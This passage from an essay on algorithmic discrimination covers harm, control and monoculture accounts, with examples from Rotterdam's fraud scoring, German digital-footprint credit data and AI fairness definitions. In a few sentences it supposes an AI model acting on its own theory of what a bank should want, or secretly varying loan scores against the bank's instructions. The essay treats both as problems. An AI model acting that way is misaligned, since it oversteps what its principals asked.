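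Kassam and Marino's test can require treating groups differently. They discuss the legal scholar Aziz Huq's proposal for criminal justice, which implies that for some crimes a Black suspect should need a higher risk score than a white suspect before the authorities act on it. Huq argues that wrongful imprisonment does more damage to Black communities, which already suffer from heavy policing. Kassam and Marino confine their argument to race in the United States, so applying it to other groups or countries goes beyond what they claim.

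Sophia Moreau also treats subordinating a group as a wrong, though as one of several. It is unclear whether these views are alternatives to the harm account, since subordination might be wrong because it harms people or because it disrespects them.

The individual and group versions give different results for cluster 14. If a poor man in the cluster loses a loan, Lippert-Rasmussen's principle gives his loss extra weight, but under Kassam and Marino's test his loss doesn't count unless the cluster follows racial lines. Group measures can mislead even when they apply. *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* points out that such accounts usually compare group averages, which ignore inequality within each group. A hiring policy could raise a disadvantaged group's average by helping its most prosperous members at the expense of poorer people outside it.

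### What a model would have to find out

The harm principle is attractive to a developer because it needs no list of protected groups and can therefore cover cluster 14. It also doesn't depend on anyone's attitude, so nobody has to decide whether software can despise people. A model could learn from cases about race and sex that people who already had little kept losing things that mattered, and look for the same pattern elsewhere.

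But the model would often be unable to see the pattern. An application form shows income and debts, but not whether a refused applicant will lose an afternoon or a house. Can developers train systems to take account of such differences? "In many situations, probably not," Thomsen answers. He thinks that developers who reduce harm as far as they can have done all we can reasonably demand. That is a fair answer about blame, but it leaves open how the model should score the application. A model helping the bank's analyst write a formula could at least ask how many other lenders use the same software and what happens to the people they refuse.

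The information that would help a model reduce harm is often about listed traits. Thomsen accepts that reducing harm will frequently mean deliberately treating groups differently. A model that had learned this might give Maria's proof a better grade than Mike's if a poor grade would hurt her more, which OpenAI's 2025 Spec forbids. In the two roommate ads, OpenAI wanted the model to cut "No white people" sooner than "No parents". A model that weighed vulnerability would do the opposite, because a parent with a small child probably has more trouble finding a room in Brooklyn than most white people do.

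Matt Cavanagh, who has written a book against equality of opportunity, objects that appeals to equality don't capture what is distinctively wrong with discrimination. The same objection applies to appeals to harm, since denting someone's car also harms them. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that discrimination can cause distinctive harms, such as shame about one's social identity, without breaking a moral rule specific to discrimination. He adds that Cavanagh's own account, which rests on unwarranted contempt, doesn't make discrimination distinctive either, because people show contempt in many other ways.

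This seems a good answer in philosophy, but it gives a model a very broad principle. Every refused loan makes somebody worse off, even when the borrower has missed three payments. Lippert-Rasmussen can explain why selecting by qualifications is usually acceptable: everyone benefits when jobs go to people who can do them. Lending to people who will repay presumably has similar benefits. But then the model has to weigh all the harms and benefits of each decision. It might even approve of the midnight deduction, if avoiding losses let the bank charge poorer daytime borrowers less. The bank asked for a credit score, and a model that did this whole calculation unasked would be acting on its own theory of what the bank should want, which OpenAI warns against.

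### Contempt that does no damage

The sexist employer whose victim soon found a better job is a problem for the harm account. In an example from Parr's *Revisiting Harmless Discrimination*, the discriminators even help their victim. A Hispanic woman called Marta applies to a law firm whose hiring committee doesn't want Hispanic colleagues. The committee accepts her application, but uses its contacts to make sure the firm she likes best offers her a job on better terms. Marta takes that job, never learns why she got it, and is grateful. Parr thinks the committee has wronged her, although it hasn't harmed her.

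Arneson's reply, as Parr quotes it, is "no harm, no wrong". Arneson imagines angrily sticking pins in a Justin Bieber doll while knowing that this can't hurt the singer, which may be stupid but is hardly immoral. Parr agrees about the doll, since the pins don't affect Bieber. He argues that bad intentions can make an act of discrimination wrong only if the act has some chance of affecting its target, but that the effect needn't be harmful. The committee's decision did affect Marta, because it changed where she works.

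Parr's answer deals only with the doll, so defenders of the harm account need another answer for Marta's case. Lippert-Rasmussen would criticise the committee's character and deny that the act itself was wrong. Another option is to find an overlooked harm. Berndt (2018), in *Harm and Discrimination*, compares a person's actual condition with what it would otherwise have been, and counts being the object of a hostile attitude as a harm even when the person's well-being is unaffected. Critics find this contrived because it applies the word "harm" to what looks like disrespect.

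Arneson replies that people who decide case by case whether their own discrimination is harmless will often get it wrong, so a flat rule against discriminating does less harm overall, even though it forbids a few harmless acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as one of five possible replies, and it seems the most useful for language models, because a developer has to choose how a model will behave in millions of conversations that nobody will review. A developer who cared only about harm could still train the model to leave "No white people" out of every ad. But a flat rule has to specify what it forbids, so the developer would again have to write a list, with harm as the reason for including each group, and cluster 14 would still not be on it.

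### Rotterdam's fraud scores

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. The investigative journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports later examined the model with *WIRED*. According to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023), Rotterdam was the only Dutch city that agreed to share its algorithm, and it handed over the training data by accident.

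The model took 315 facts about each person and ran them through 500 decision trees, as *rotterdam risk scores* explains. Investigators then looked into people with the highest scores. Global Voices lists age, sex, marital status, language skills and the length of a person's last relationship among the inputs. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* adds address, mental health history and hobbies. Race, ethnicity and place of birth were not among them, and the city had tried to remove some proxies, according to the *WIRED* investigation as republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The inputs divide up roughly like this:

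| Input | Status |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status | Protected in at least some settings |
| Mental health history | Can reveal a disability, which is protected |
| Language skills | Proxy for ethnicity |
| Address | Possible proxy for ethnicity |
| Hobbies, length of last relationship | Neither, as far as anyone has shown |

According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund version, women, parents, young people, people who weren't fluent in Dutch and people struggling to find work tended to score higher, and single mothers did especially badly. The model rated Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two, as high risk. The city has investigated her repeatedly, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023).

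A model that protected only listed groups would object to the use of sex, and to language skills if it recognised them as a proxy, but it would accept the hobbies. The harm principle applies to all 315 inputs. People on welfare are near the bottom of any scale of well-being, and an investigation threatens the income they live on. Someone in Imane's position also resembles the two people in the last row of the loan table, because she suffers the same loss repeatedly.

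The city could weigh the money it recovered from fraud against this harm. But Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics expert whom the journalists consulted, described the model as essentially "random guessing". If she is right, the city gained little from it that simpler methods wouldn't have provided. Even a model that is nearly useless at finding fraud could still send investigators to single mothers more often than to other people.

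If the city can investigate only a fixed number of people each year, replacing the model with a lottery would not change the number of investigations. This is Thomsen's musical chairs again, except that everyone involved is already poor. The harm account still gives some reason to prefer the lottery. The lottery would rarely pick the same person several times, and it would move some investigations away from people who may find them hardest to cope with, such as a mother who has to answer officials in a language she barely speaks. The strength of that reason depends on how investigations affect people, which none of the inputs describe.

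Kassam and Marino's test supports a more direct complaint if we extend it to the Netherlands and to sex as well as race. The model added to the disadvantages of women and migrants, which counts against it even if an investigation is equally unpleasant for everybody. But the test gives no grounds for complaint to a Dutch man whom the model flagged because of his hobbies.

The city paused the model in 2021, after government-backed outside auditors found two problems. Some of the data risked producing biased results, and both versions of the harm account can explain why that is a problem. People also had no way to tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Someone the city never investigated could make this second complaint, even if they had lost nothing that would count as a harm under either version.

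## Control over one's own prospects

Welfare recipients in Rotterdam couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, so they couldn't do anything about it. Some philosophers and lawyers think this loss of control is a large part of what makes discrimination wrong. On their view, the bank's ten-point deduction is a problem partly because applicants didn't know to avoid it. Many of those who applied at midnight could have waited until noon, and probably would have if they had known.

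### Living without a trait before one's eyes

According to *The Importance of a Pluralist Account of Discrimination* (2020), Sophia Moreau holds that discrimination can wrong people by unfairly subordinating them, infringing their *deliberative freedom* or denying them basic goods. None of these wrongs reduces to another, but Moreau thinks each is a way of failing to treat someone as an equal.

In *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, Moreau defines this freedom as being able to decide how to live without having to treat certain traits, or other people's assumptions about them, as costs, and without having those traits always "before one's eyes". It covers action as well as thought. If every landlord in a neighbourhood turns away people of someone's ethnicity, that person isn't free to live there, even if they don't know it.

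In one of Moreau's examples, a Colorado baker who objected to same-sex marriage refused to make a wedding cake for two men, Craig and Mullins. Another shop then gave them a cake with a rainbow on it for free, so it is hard to say that they ended up materially worse off. Moreau thinks they still had a complaint, because the refusal meant they had to think about their sexuality while planning a wedding.

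Nobody has a right to complete deliberative freedom. A believer's pilgrimage may be expensive because few other people make it, but others don't owe her the fare. Moreau proposes that people have a right to a particular freedom when denying it would fail to respect them as equally capable of running their own lives. The relevant factors are whether the burden comes from a person's own choices or from other people's assumptions about them, how far it spreads, how important the affected goals are to them, and what other people would lose. A woman has such a right when a hockey league bars her for being a woman, but a man who misses out because Canada has many good hockey players does not.

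*Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination* raises the objection that many restrictions on deliberative freedom aren't morally troubling, even before anyone weighs the reasons for them. Moreau can accept this, since she objects only to restrictions that violate a right. But then her account depends mostly on the judgment about respect, which is hard to apply to the midnight applicants.

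People who apply at midnight don't think about the hour, because they don't know it counts, but they still lose some freedom of action. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines an employer who discriminates against women while convincing applicants that sex makes no difference, and Moreau replies that the women still lack the opportunity they believe they have. Someone who thinks the bank will judge a midnight application like any other also lacks the opportunity they believe they have. But Moreau says that no one has a right not to have their green eyes held against them, because an employer who acts on such a whim isn't failing to respect anybody's autonomy. The bank's deduction for applying late seems closer to the green eyes case than to the hockey league case, unless the bank made it because it assumes that people who are up late are disorganised.

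Moreau doesn't confine deliberative freedom to listed traits. The prohibited grounds have a "heuristic role", meaning they point to the traits that most often burden people in this way. A model that learned this principle would check the traits on its list first, and could then consider others.

### How a system makes a trait unchangeable

Wachter also starts from freedom, but her theory doesn't require anyone to hold assumptions about a group. She finds that theories of equality which disagree about much else share a commitment to basic liberties and to access to things like education, work, credit and housing, so that people can pursue their own goals. Criteria for allocating these goods are a compromise. Lenders and employers want discretion, and applicants want to know where their choices will lead. Wachter proposes four features of good criteria:

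- **Stability.** The criteria stay much the same for long enough that people can plan around them.
- **Transparency.** People can learn what counts, either because the decision-maker tells them or because they can work it out from earlier cases.
- **Empirical coherence.** The criteria have a proven connection with the decision, or at least an intuitive one.
- **Normative and ethical acceptability.** The criteria comply with the law and with social norms.

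A minimum income for a mortgage does fairly well on all four. A couple can learn the figure years ahead and see why a bank would care about it, and one of them can take a better-paid job.

*Artificial immutability* is what happens when a system takes that kind of planning away. Nothing about a person's birth or body need fix the trait. People can't control it because of how the system uses it, and Wachter gives five sources of the problem:

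- **Opacity.** People don't know which data the system uses, which group it has put them in or what the group means for the decision. They can't act on a rule they don't know exists.
- **Vagueness.** They know a little, but not enough to act on. If a bank says only that it considers "online behaviour", an applicant may want to improve theirs and have no idea what good online behaviour is.
- **Instability.** The rule changes as the system learns. Someone can spend a year meeting a criterion that has stopped counting by the time they apply.
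- **Involuntariness and invisibility.** The system records things people do without meaning to or without noticing, such as eye movements in a video interview or clicks on a page. Few people can sweat less on purpose.
- **Lack of a social concept.** No human idea corresponds to the group, as with a pattern of pixels or the signals from a phone's motion sensor. People can't try to leave a group if they can't think of what it would take to leave.

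More information would deal with opacity and vagueness but wouldn't help much with the other problems. The bank could give its midnight applicants control by adding a sentence to the form, because they could then apply at another time. But Wachter points out that knowing about eye-tracking software doesn't let people control how their eyes move. Similarly, the people in cluster 14 still wouldn't know how to type differently if the bank sent them the entire formula.

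A model is unlikely to learn this principle from a list of protected traits alone. Cases like Mike and Maria's vary who the person is but not what the person knows about the marking. To train a model to take into account whether a criterion is hidden, a developer would have to include pairs of cases with the same criterion, kept secret in one and made public in the other.

### Questions for a scoring rule

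We can turn Wachter's theory into questions that a model could ask about each input when an analyst wants a scoring formula:

1. Can applicants find out that the input counts, early enough to do something about it?
2. Can they find out which way it counts, and roughly how much?
3. Will it still count in the same way once they have acted?
4. Can they change it on purpose, at a price they can afford?
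5. Can anyone describe it in ordinary words?
6. If the answer to any of these is no, does the lender have a good enough reason to use it anyway?

The words "early enough" in the first question matter because nobody can change the past. A borrower who missed three payments last spring can't undo that, but knew at the time that lenders would mind. The condition about price isn't in Wachter's list of sources, but credit scoring shows why a model needs it.

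### Predicting default from an email address

The midnight applicants are invented, but they have real counterparts in Germany. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) studied 270,399 purchases from an online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sent the furniture first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each purchase was a small loan. If a customer ignored three reminders, the shop passed the debt to a collection agency, and the researchers counted it as a default.

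The shop recorded ten facts about how each customer had used its website. Among them were the type of device, the operating system, the email provider, the time of day, whether the customer mistyped their email address and whether they wrote their name or address without capitals. For 254,808 of the purchases, the shop also had a credit score from a private bureau. About 0.9% of these ended in default, but the rate varied a good deal:

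| What the shop recorded | Share who defaulted | Could customers change it if they knew? |
|---|---|---|
| Email provider | T-Online 0.51%, Yahoo 1.96% | Yes, but a T-Online address came with a paid package |
| Operating system | iOS 1.07%, Android 1.79% | Yes, by buying an Apple device |
| Time of purchase | Midnight to 6 a.m. 1.97% | Usually |
| Mistyped email address | 5.09% | Only by checking what they type |

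Combining these facts separated customers further. The rate was 0.36% for people with a Mac and a T-Online email address, and 4.30% for people with an Android device and a Yahoo email address.

Berg and colleagues measured accuracy by the *area under the curve*, which is the chance that a model will rate a randomly chosen customer who paid as safer than a randomly chosen one who defaulted. Guessing gives 50%. The bureau's score reached 68.3%, the ten facts alone 69.6%, and both together 73.6%. The correlation between the two sources was only about 10%, so the shop could learn something from each that it couldn't learn from the other.

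These figures cover only customers the shop had accepted, since it turned away anyone with a predicted default rate above 10%. In a conference discussion of the paper, Wang (2019) found the evidence convincing but raised minor questions about how the sample was selected and whether the results carry over to long-term loans. Berg and colleagues have some evidence that the results do carry over. Among returning customers, those whose digital footprint had looked better than their credit score tended to see that score improve, on average a little over a year later.

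Some of the ten facts may be proxies for listed traits. Adding age, region and month to the model barely changed the results, although T-Online's advantage shrank slightly, probably because its customers are older. The researchers don't report a test for ethnicity or religion. They think the device is a proxy for income, which few lists include.

Most of the ten facts fail the first two questions. As the researchers note, people usually leave these traces without thinking, so a customer ordering a sofa at 1 a.m. is unlikely to suspect that the hour matters. Mistyping an address also fails the fourth question, since nobody does it on purpose. The email provider and the device fail it only for customers who can't afford the better-scoring kind, but those customers most need the option to pay later. All ten pass the last of Wachter's tests, because anyone can understand "Android" and "night".

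In their working paper, Berg and colleagues reported that the footprint equalled or exceeded the credit score. In the final version, published in 2020, they reported that it matched the score, and that using it affects who gets credit and reduces defaults. European law has since moved some way towards giving borrowers more control. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began when a phone company refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month, the EU Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of how an automated credit assessment used their data. Giving them a formula isn't enough, but telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be. People can therefore get answers to the first two of the six questions, but only after they have been refused.

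### What happens when everyone knows the rule

Lenders have a reason to keep their criteria secret, since people who know them can cheat. Berg and colleagues explain this using the economics of signals. If risky borrowers can copy safe ones at no cost, everyone looks the same and the signal is worthless. If copying is expensive enough, only some people will do it, and the signal may become more informative.

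If the shop announced that it scores people lower for writing in lower case, everyone would start using capitals, including people who don't intend to pay, and capitals would no longer help the shop predict who will. If it announced that it prefers Apple devices, the type of device would probably still be useful for prediction, because not everyone can buy one from Apple. A lender that publishes its rules and keeps only the inputs that still work may therefore be left with ones that poor people can't afford to change. This is why the fourth question includes price.

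The bank's deduction is like the lower case. Waiting until noon is easy for most people, so if the bank printed the rule on its form, future defaulters would apply at noon like everybody else. The deduction is useful only while applicants don't know about it. A model helping the bank's analyst could ask whether the bank would be willing to print the rule, since the analyst would learn a lot from the answer about what kind of rule it is.

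Some criteria don't need to be secret. If a bank announces that it rewards people who pay their bills on time, some will start paying on time to get a better score, and they will be better borrowers for it. In general, publicity does little damage to a criterion that helps cause repayment, but it can make a criterion useless if it is merely correlated with repayment. So empirical coherence and transparency support each other, at least if coherence means more than correlation.

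Deciding what to disclose is harder when a lender is checking for fraud. Between 10% and 15% of the shop's defaults were fraud cases, and fraudsters more often had numbers in their email addresses, perhaps because they create addresses in batches. Disclosing this pattern would only help fraudsters avoid detection. It seems reasonable for a lender to keep such a check secret if it leads to a request for identification, but less reasonable if it lowers the score of every honest customer with a number in their address.

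Publicity can also burden honest people. Berg and colleagues worry that customers will become afraid to express themselves online and will think constantly about the traces they leave. They mention the company Pentaquark, whose scoring model rejected people who wrote a lot about their souls on Facebook. If the bank announces its rule, the nurse coming off a shift gains control in Wachter's sense, but she now has to stay awake to fill in a form at an hour the rule doesn't penalize. Having to plan her paperwork this way resembles the burden that Moreau describes. It may be better to leave out inputs that affect daily life this much than to disclose them.

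### Whether people need control

Wachter writes that decision criteria should rest "solely on characteristics within a person's control", apart from justified exceptions. A lottery is a counterexample. When a popular school draws names from a hat, no family can influence the result, yet many people think this is fair. Wachter acknowledges that many scholars think random decisions by private companies may even be fairer than the alternatives, because random decisions don't depend on whether someone belongs to a protected group.

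One response is to distinguish control over a result from the ability to plan for it. A family that knows it has a one in five chance can apply to other schools. A lottery also gives everyone the same chance, while the bank secretly gives midnight applicants a worse one. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, draws on work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that separates two meanings of "arbitrary". A decision can be arbitrary because the decision-maker applies the rules inconsistently, which stops people from planning effectively. It can also be arbitrary because there is no good reason for the rule, even if it is applied consistently, as when a coach picks runners by the colour of their shoes.

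A public lottery avoids inconsistency, and there is good reason to use one when candidates are equally deserving. But the chapter adds that we wouldn't tolerate a lender who flipped coins, because decisions with such serious consequences need a justification. So the lottery counts against the claim that people must control the criteria, but not against Wachter's four features, because a well-run lottery with published odds could have all of them.

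Another objection is that nearly every rule a machine learns would fail. Wachter accepts this, and says that AI makes the four features effectively impossible to achieve. Older methods don't do very well either. The credit score in the German study combined bank records, phone and utility bills and sociodemographic data, and few customers could have said how much each counted. A model that had to reject every formula that left people with less than full control would be no use to the analyst.

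It makes more sense to treat control as a matter of degree, as Wachter does with opacity, and to compare formulas by how much control they give people. At the furniture shop, dropping the whole footprint would have reduced accuracy from 73.6% to 68.3%, and some of that loss might fall on people with no credit history. The shop had 15,591 purchases by customers without a bureau score, and the footprint predicted their defaults about as well as everyone else's, with 68.3% accuracy on purchases that the researchers hadn't used to build the model. A young person can't quickly acquire ten years of repaid loans, so a lender that looks only at credit history offers them less control than one that also looks at their email address.

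### How much the exception decides

Wachter allows decision-makers to use traits that people can't control if the use is justified, as when basketball teams select by height or airlines select pilots by eyesight. She also recognises that nobody should have to reverse certain choices, such as pregnancy and perhaps owning a dog. This suggests that a criterion's acceptability depends on its justification alone, whether or not people can control what it measures.

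The standard of justification isn't very clear. Wachter requires a causal or empirically proven relationship, or at least an intuitive one, and says that correlation isn't enough. But a pattern in 254,808 purchases is empirical by most standards, and people are good at thinking of intuitive links once they have seen a pattern. Berg and colleagues suggest that the time of purchase reveals self-control. That is possible, but it may also reflect having a baby to care for. Responding to a talk by Wachter, Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, says that a customer's browser might accurately explain why a bank refused a loan without being a valid or justifiable reason. Many people would agree, but it leaves open what makes a reason valid.

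Wachter aims to show that people lack control over these criteria, and she leaves open when using them is justified. The theory can then be used only to decide when a lender owes people a justification. A bank must defend a secret criterion in a way that it need not defend one that people know about, understand and can reasonably meet. This is still useful for cluster 14, because the lender would have to give reasons even though the group has no history, name or resemblance to any listed group.

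For the content of the justification, Wachter relies on earlier work. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose that anyone who draws important conclusions about people from their data should have to explain three things beforehand:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the conclusion;
- why the conclusion is relevant and acceptable for the decision; and
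- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could also challenge an unreasonable conclusion afterwards. The bank could show that its midnight applicants default slightly more often. It would have more trouble explaining why the hour at which someone fills in a form should affect whether they get a loan, but it could try, and an applicant could reply that she was feeding a baby. With cluster 14, the bank could show only that the label predicts default. Neither side knows what the label means, so an applicant would have no basis for challenging the conclusion. A model designing the formula would have good reason to tell the analyst to leave the label out.

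## Protecting individuals without naming groups

If a bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, the other 300 form a group with an approval rate of 0%, compared with 100% for everyone else. This is true whichever 700 it approves, so no rule that approves some applicants and rejects others can give all possible groups equal results.

Defining a group by the result is legitimate if the bank uses a fixed formula, because we can describe the same 300 people without mentioning the decision, as those whose income, debts and hour of application add up to a score below 60. In a lottery, by contrast, everyone has the same 70% chance of winning before the draw, and the 300 losers have nothing in common until they lose.

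Aiming for equal accuracy doesn't avoid the problem. A forecast is *calibrated* for a group if 5% of the members given a 5% risk of default do default, and the same holds at every other level of risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lily Hu argued in 2025 that only a perfectly accurate forecast can be calibrated for every group people belong to. For example, the people who will default are a group, and a forecast is calibrated for them only if it gives each of them a 100% risk.

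Some rule therefore has to limit which groups count. A developer's list or a requirement that groups be socially salient would do this, but both leave out cluster 14. Another option is to protect individuals without first identifying the right groups.

### Disadvantage that keeps happening

The philosopher Zeiser concludes that we should prevent algorithms from disproportionately disadvantaging particular individuals, rather than try to protect algorithmic groups. Zeiser thinks "discrimination" is an adequate word for what happens to a group that means little or nothing to anyone, such as people born on a Tuesday, if the group is *systematically* disadvantaged. But we currently lack the information to say whether any algorithmic group is disadvantaged in this way, which makes such groups hard to protect.

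To show that the bank's midnight applicants are systematically disadvantaged, someone would need to know how many lenders mark down late applications, and lenders don't share their formulas. With cluster 14, the software might regroup everybody before anyone had gathered the figures. A person who keeps being refused is still there the next year, though, so somebody could count that person's refusals.

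Counting refusals can miss a small disadvantage spread over many people, though. Suppose every lender in a city takes ten points off late applications, and as a result 10,000 people are each refused one loan they would otherwise have got. If none of them is refused everywhere, a search for people in extreme difficulty won't find them. To detect this kind of disadvantage, we have to compare groups again.

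Computer scientists have proposed several definitions of fairness that don't need a list of protected attributes. They differ in how they limit which comparisons matter.

### Similar people, similar treatment

*Individual fairness* requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of methods for cases where data on traits such as race are missing, express it as an inequality:

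D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L × d(x, y)

Here x and y are two applicants, d measures how different they are, D measures how different their results are, and L is a constant that sets how strict the rule is. Suppose the results are scores out of 100, d runs from 0 for identical applicants to 1 for the most different, and L is 100. The scores of two applicants at a distance of 0.02 may then differ by at most two points.

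Two people have the same income, debts and payment record, but one applied at 2 a.m. If d ignores the hour, the distance between them is zero and the bank cannot deduct any points for the late application. If d puts them 0.1 apart because of the hour, the rule allows a deduction of up to ten points. The inequality is the same in both cases, so whether the late applicant has a complaint depends entirely on d.

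Wang and colleagues note that choosing this measure often requires expert input. A lending expert can say how well the hour predicts default, but that doesn't settle whether the hour *should* make two people count as different. We need a view about relevance, control, or another consideration that individual fairness seemed to let us avoid.

OpenAI's example of grading a proof for Mike and for Maria closely fits the definition of individual fairness. Identical proofs are at distance zero whoever wrote them, so the rule would protect a dog owner as well as a woman. A model could learn individual fairness from such cases and still be unable to apply it to scoring loans, because a loan application contains nothing like the proof, which can be judged without considering who submitted it.

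Oddly, the definition also rules out sharp cut-offs. If the bank approves only applicants who score 60 or more, one on 59 is rejected and an almost identical one on 61 is approved. To comply, the bank could raise the chance of approval steadily from zero at a score of 50 to 100% at 70, which would give these two applicants chances of 45% and 55%. Consistency between individuals also doesn't guarantee anything about groups. Wang and colleagues warn that enforcing it uniformly can restrict the predictions for some subgroups more than for others.

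### Checking billions of groups

Another approach still uses groups but checks a large number of them. *Subgroup fairness* requires that no group in a chosen class fare much worse than people in general. In one version, an auditor multiplies a group's share of the applicants by the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate, then checks that the result is below a set limit. *Multicalibration* requires forecasts to be approximately calibrated for every group in the class, including groups that overlap.

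The class of groups has to be limited even when the data are simple. Suppose the bank records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether they applied at night and whether they typed their name in capitals. A group's definition can require a yes on each fact, require a no, or ignore it. That makes 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible groups, and every applicant belongs to more than a million of them.

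The bank's 6,600 applications can cover at most 6,600 of the 1,048,576 complete profiles, so nearly all of the most specific groups are empty. Many other groups contain only one or two people, too few to estimate a default rate. Even if the bank could test all 3.5 billion groups at the usual 5% level, a perfectly fair rule would appear unfair to about 174 million of them by chance.

An auditor can manage to check the 800 groups defined by one or two of the facts. But this leaves out groups defined by three, such as people who apply at night, use an Android phone and type without capitals, and these may be the people the formula misjudges.

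An audit can also miss unfair treatment of a group because the group is small. If the bank approves 70% of applicants overall and the auditor's limit is 0.01, a group with 1% of the applicants passes even if the bank rejects all of them, since 0.01 × 0.70 is 0.007. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman object to ignoring small groups. They compare a person whom a system persistently misjudges to the biblical Job, and they want to protect even one such person.

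Somebody also has to choose the 20 facts. The auditor can't describe cluster 14 if the bank leaves out keystrokes. But if the bank includes every fact it has, the auditor needs a reason to investigate some gaps before others. Choosing the class is much like writing a list of protected groups, although a class can cover thousands of combinations that nobody would have thought to name.

Multicalibration gives the midnight applicants little protection. Suppose nothing else in their files accounts for their 8% default rate. A formula that ignores the hour and forecasts 5% for all of them underestimates their risk, so multicalibration would require the bank to raise the forecast. It would rule out a penalty that exaggerated the difference between day and night applicants, but it supports having some penalty.

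The entry *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses Eva's view that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier, and offers airport security as a counterexample. Airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden, and most people think this is fairer than searching only the riskier passengers.

### The worst-off group, whoever they are

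A developer who doesn't know which groups to check can set a minimum group size, say a tenth of all applicants, and look for the formula that gives the best results for the worst-served group of at least that size. In training, this means giving extra weight to the people the formula currently gets most wrong. Nobody needs to know what those people have in common, so the method could help cluster 14 even if nobody knew the cluster existed.

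But if any set of people can be a group, the worst-served tenth of 1,000 applicants is the 100 people with the largest errors. Some may be people the formula is poorly suited to, while others may be reliable borrowers who unexpectedly lost their jobs or people whose records contain a typo. Wang and colleagues warn that these methods can be highly sensitive to outliers and may not reach communities that are actually disadvantaged.

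They link the approach to John Rawls's principle of improving the position of the least advantaged, but their formula minimises the variance between groups' average benefits, which is a different aim. If two groups each have an average benefit of 40, the variance is zero, but the worse-off group does better when the benefits are 50 and 70. The unequal result is better under Rawls's principle. Thomsen, who saw no point in making a tumour program less accurate for the majority, would also prefer it.

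Developers also have to define "worst off." If it means having the largest forecasting error, a rich applicant whom the bank badly misjudges counts as worse off than a poor applicant whom it judges correctly and turns away. A developer who finds that absurd has to include something about people's lives in the measure, which makes it a version of the harm account.

### An arbitrary rule that everyone uses

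All these definitions can be applied to one bank's formula. Creel and Hellman think it matters more how many other decision-makers use that formula.

They imagine a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary in the sense that it doesn't serve even the manager's own aims. But employers don't owe applicants efficiency in pursuing those aims, so a candidate with brown laces has no moral complaint about the arbitrariness itself. The candidate would have a complaint if they had relied on other criteria the employer advertised, or if the laces were a way of excluding people by race. Wachter is more demanding and would ask a lender to justify a criterion that people can't control, even if no other lender used it.

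Suppose that most employers in the industry buy the same software, and that it has learned to prefer purple laces because of an accident in its training data. The candidate with brown laces can't get an interview anywhere. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of a large part of working life requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. A rule that predicts performance has some justification because it helps employers, but that might not be enough when the exclusion is severe. The strength of the complaint depends on how many opportunities the person loses and how much they matter.

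Creel and Hellman think this would be objectionable on several theories, including ones about autonomy, social hierarchy and the claims of the worst off, and they don't commit to any one of them. The problem can arise even when the software passes every standard test of group fairness, because it may keep misjudging the same few people while its group averages look fine.

Having more vendors wouldn't necessarily help, because companies that train on the same data can pick up the same accidental patterns. Creel and Hellman give the example of image classifiers that different teams trained on one large collection of photographs. Many of these classifiers came to rely on the background.

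In later work, Creel bases the objection on contractualism, the view that an arrangement is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles behind it. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the argument is that people whom a shared algorithm excludes everywhere could reasonably reject that system if a feasible, low-cost alternative would reduce exclusion overall rather than shift it onto other people. If every lender penalised late applications, the midnight applicants could probably reject the system on these grounds, because the hour improves the forecasts only slightly and lenders could drop it at little cost.

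### Ten screeners or one

Suppose 10,240 people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them.

| How the employers screen | Total rejections | People whom all ten reject |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent tools | 51,200 | 10 |
| Five independent tools, two employers each | 51,200 | 320 |
| One shared tool | 51,200 | 5,120 |

With independent tools, the chance of ten rejections is one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. A shared tool raises that chance to one half, because the first rejection guarantees the other nine. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this effect by dividing the observed rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate we would expect if the systems were independent. For the shared tool in the table, the result is 512.

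Real employers are never quite independent, because they want some of the same things. If a person can't do the job, ten careful managers may all correctly reject them. The ratio therefore measures how much the screeners agree, but not whether they are right.

Creel and Hellman's remedy is to choose among equally accurate formulas at random. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified, and a developer can build ten formulas, each of which finds nine of them and misses a different one. If every employer uses the same formula, the qualified applicant it misses, Juan, never gets an interview. If the system picks one of the ten formulas at random for each decision, it misses Juan about one time in ten. The employers lose no accuracy, and whenever Juan does get through, it is because a reasonably good formula classified him as qualified, whereas a coin flip would ignore his qualifications.

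Randomising between formulas works only if several are about equally good. When one is clearly better, an employer that randomises accepts extra mistakes to spread them around. Thomsen's musical chairs objection also applies, since someone else misses out when Juan succeeds, but missing one interview is easier to bear than missing all of them.

Language models raise the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates firms that use language models to rank job applicants. If ten firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, about 5.6% of applicants would get no interviews. Exclusion was much more common when all the firms used the same model than when each used a randomly chosen one. It was only somewhat more common when the firms used various models from one company, or all used recent models. The simulation doesn't account for whether the excluded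 applicants were suited to the job.

A model that scores one application at one bank can't tell whether other lenders have refused the same person. If it secretly varied its scores to spread refusals around, it would be disregarding the bank's instructions. The principle is more useful to a developer who knows that fifty banks use the model. It is also useful to a model that is designing a scoring formula. The model could give the analyst several equally accurate formulas and explain why the bank might want to alternate between them.

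### Four million job applications

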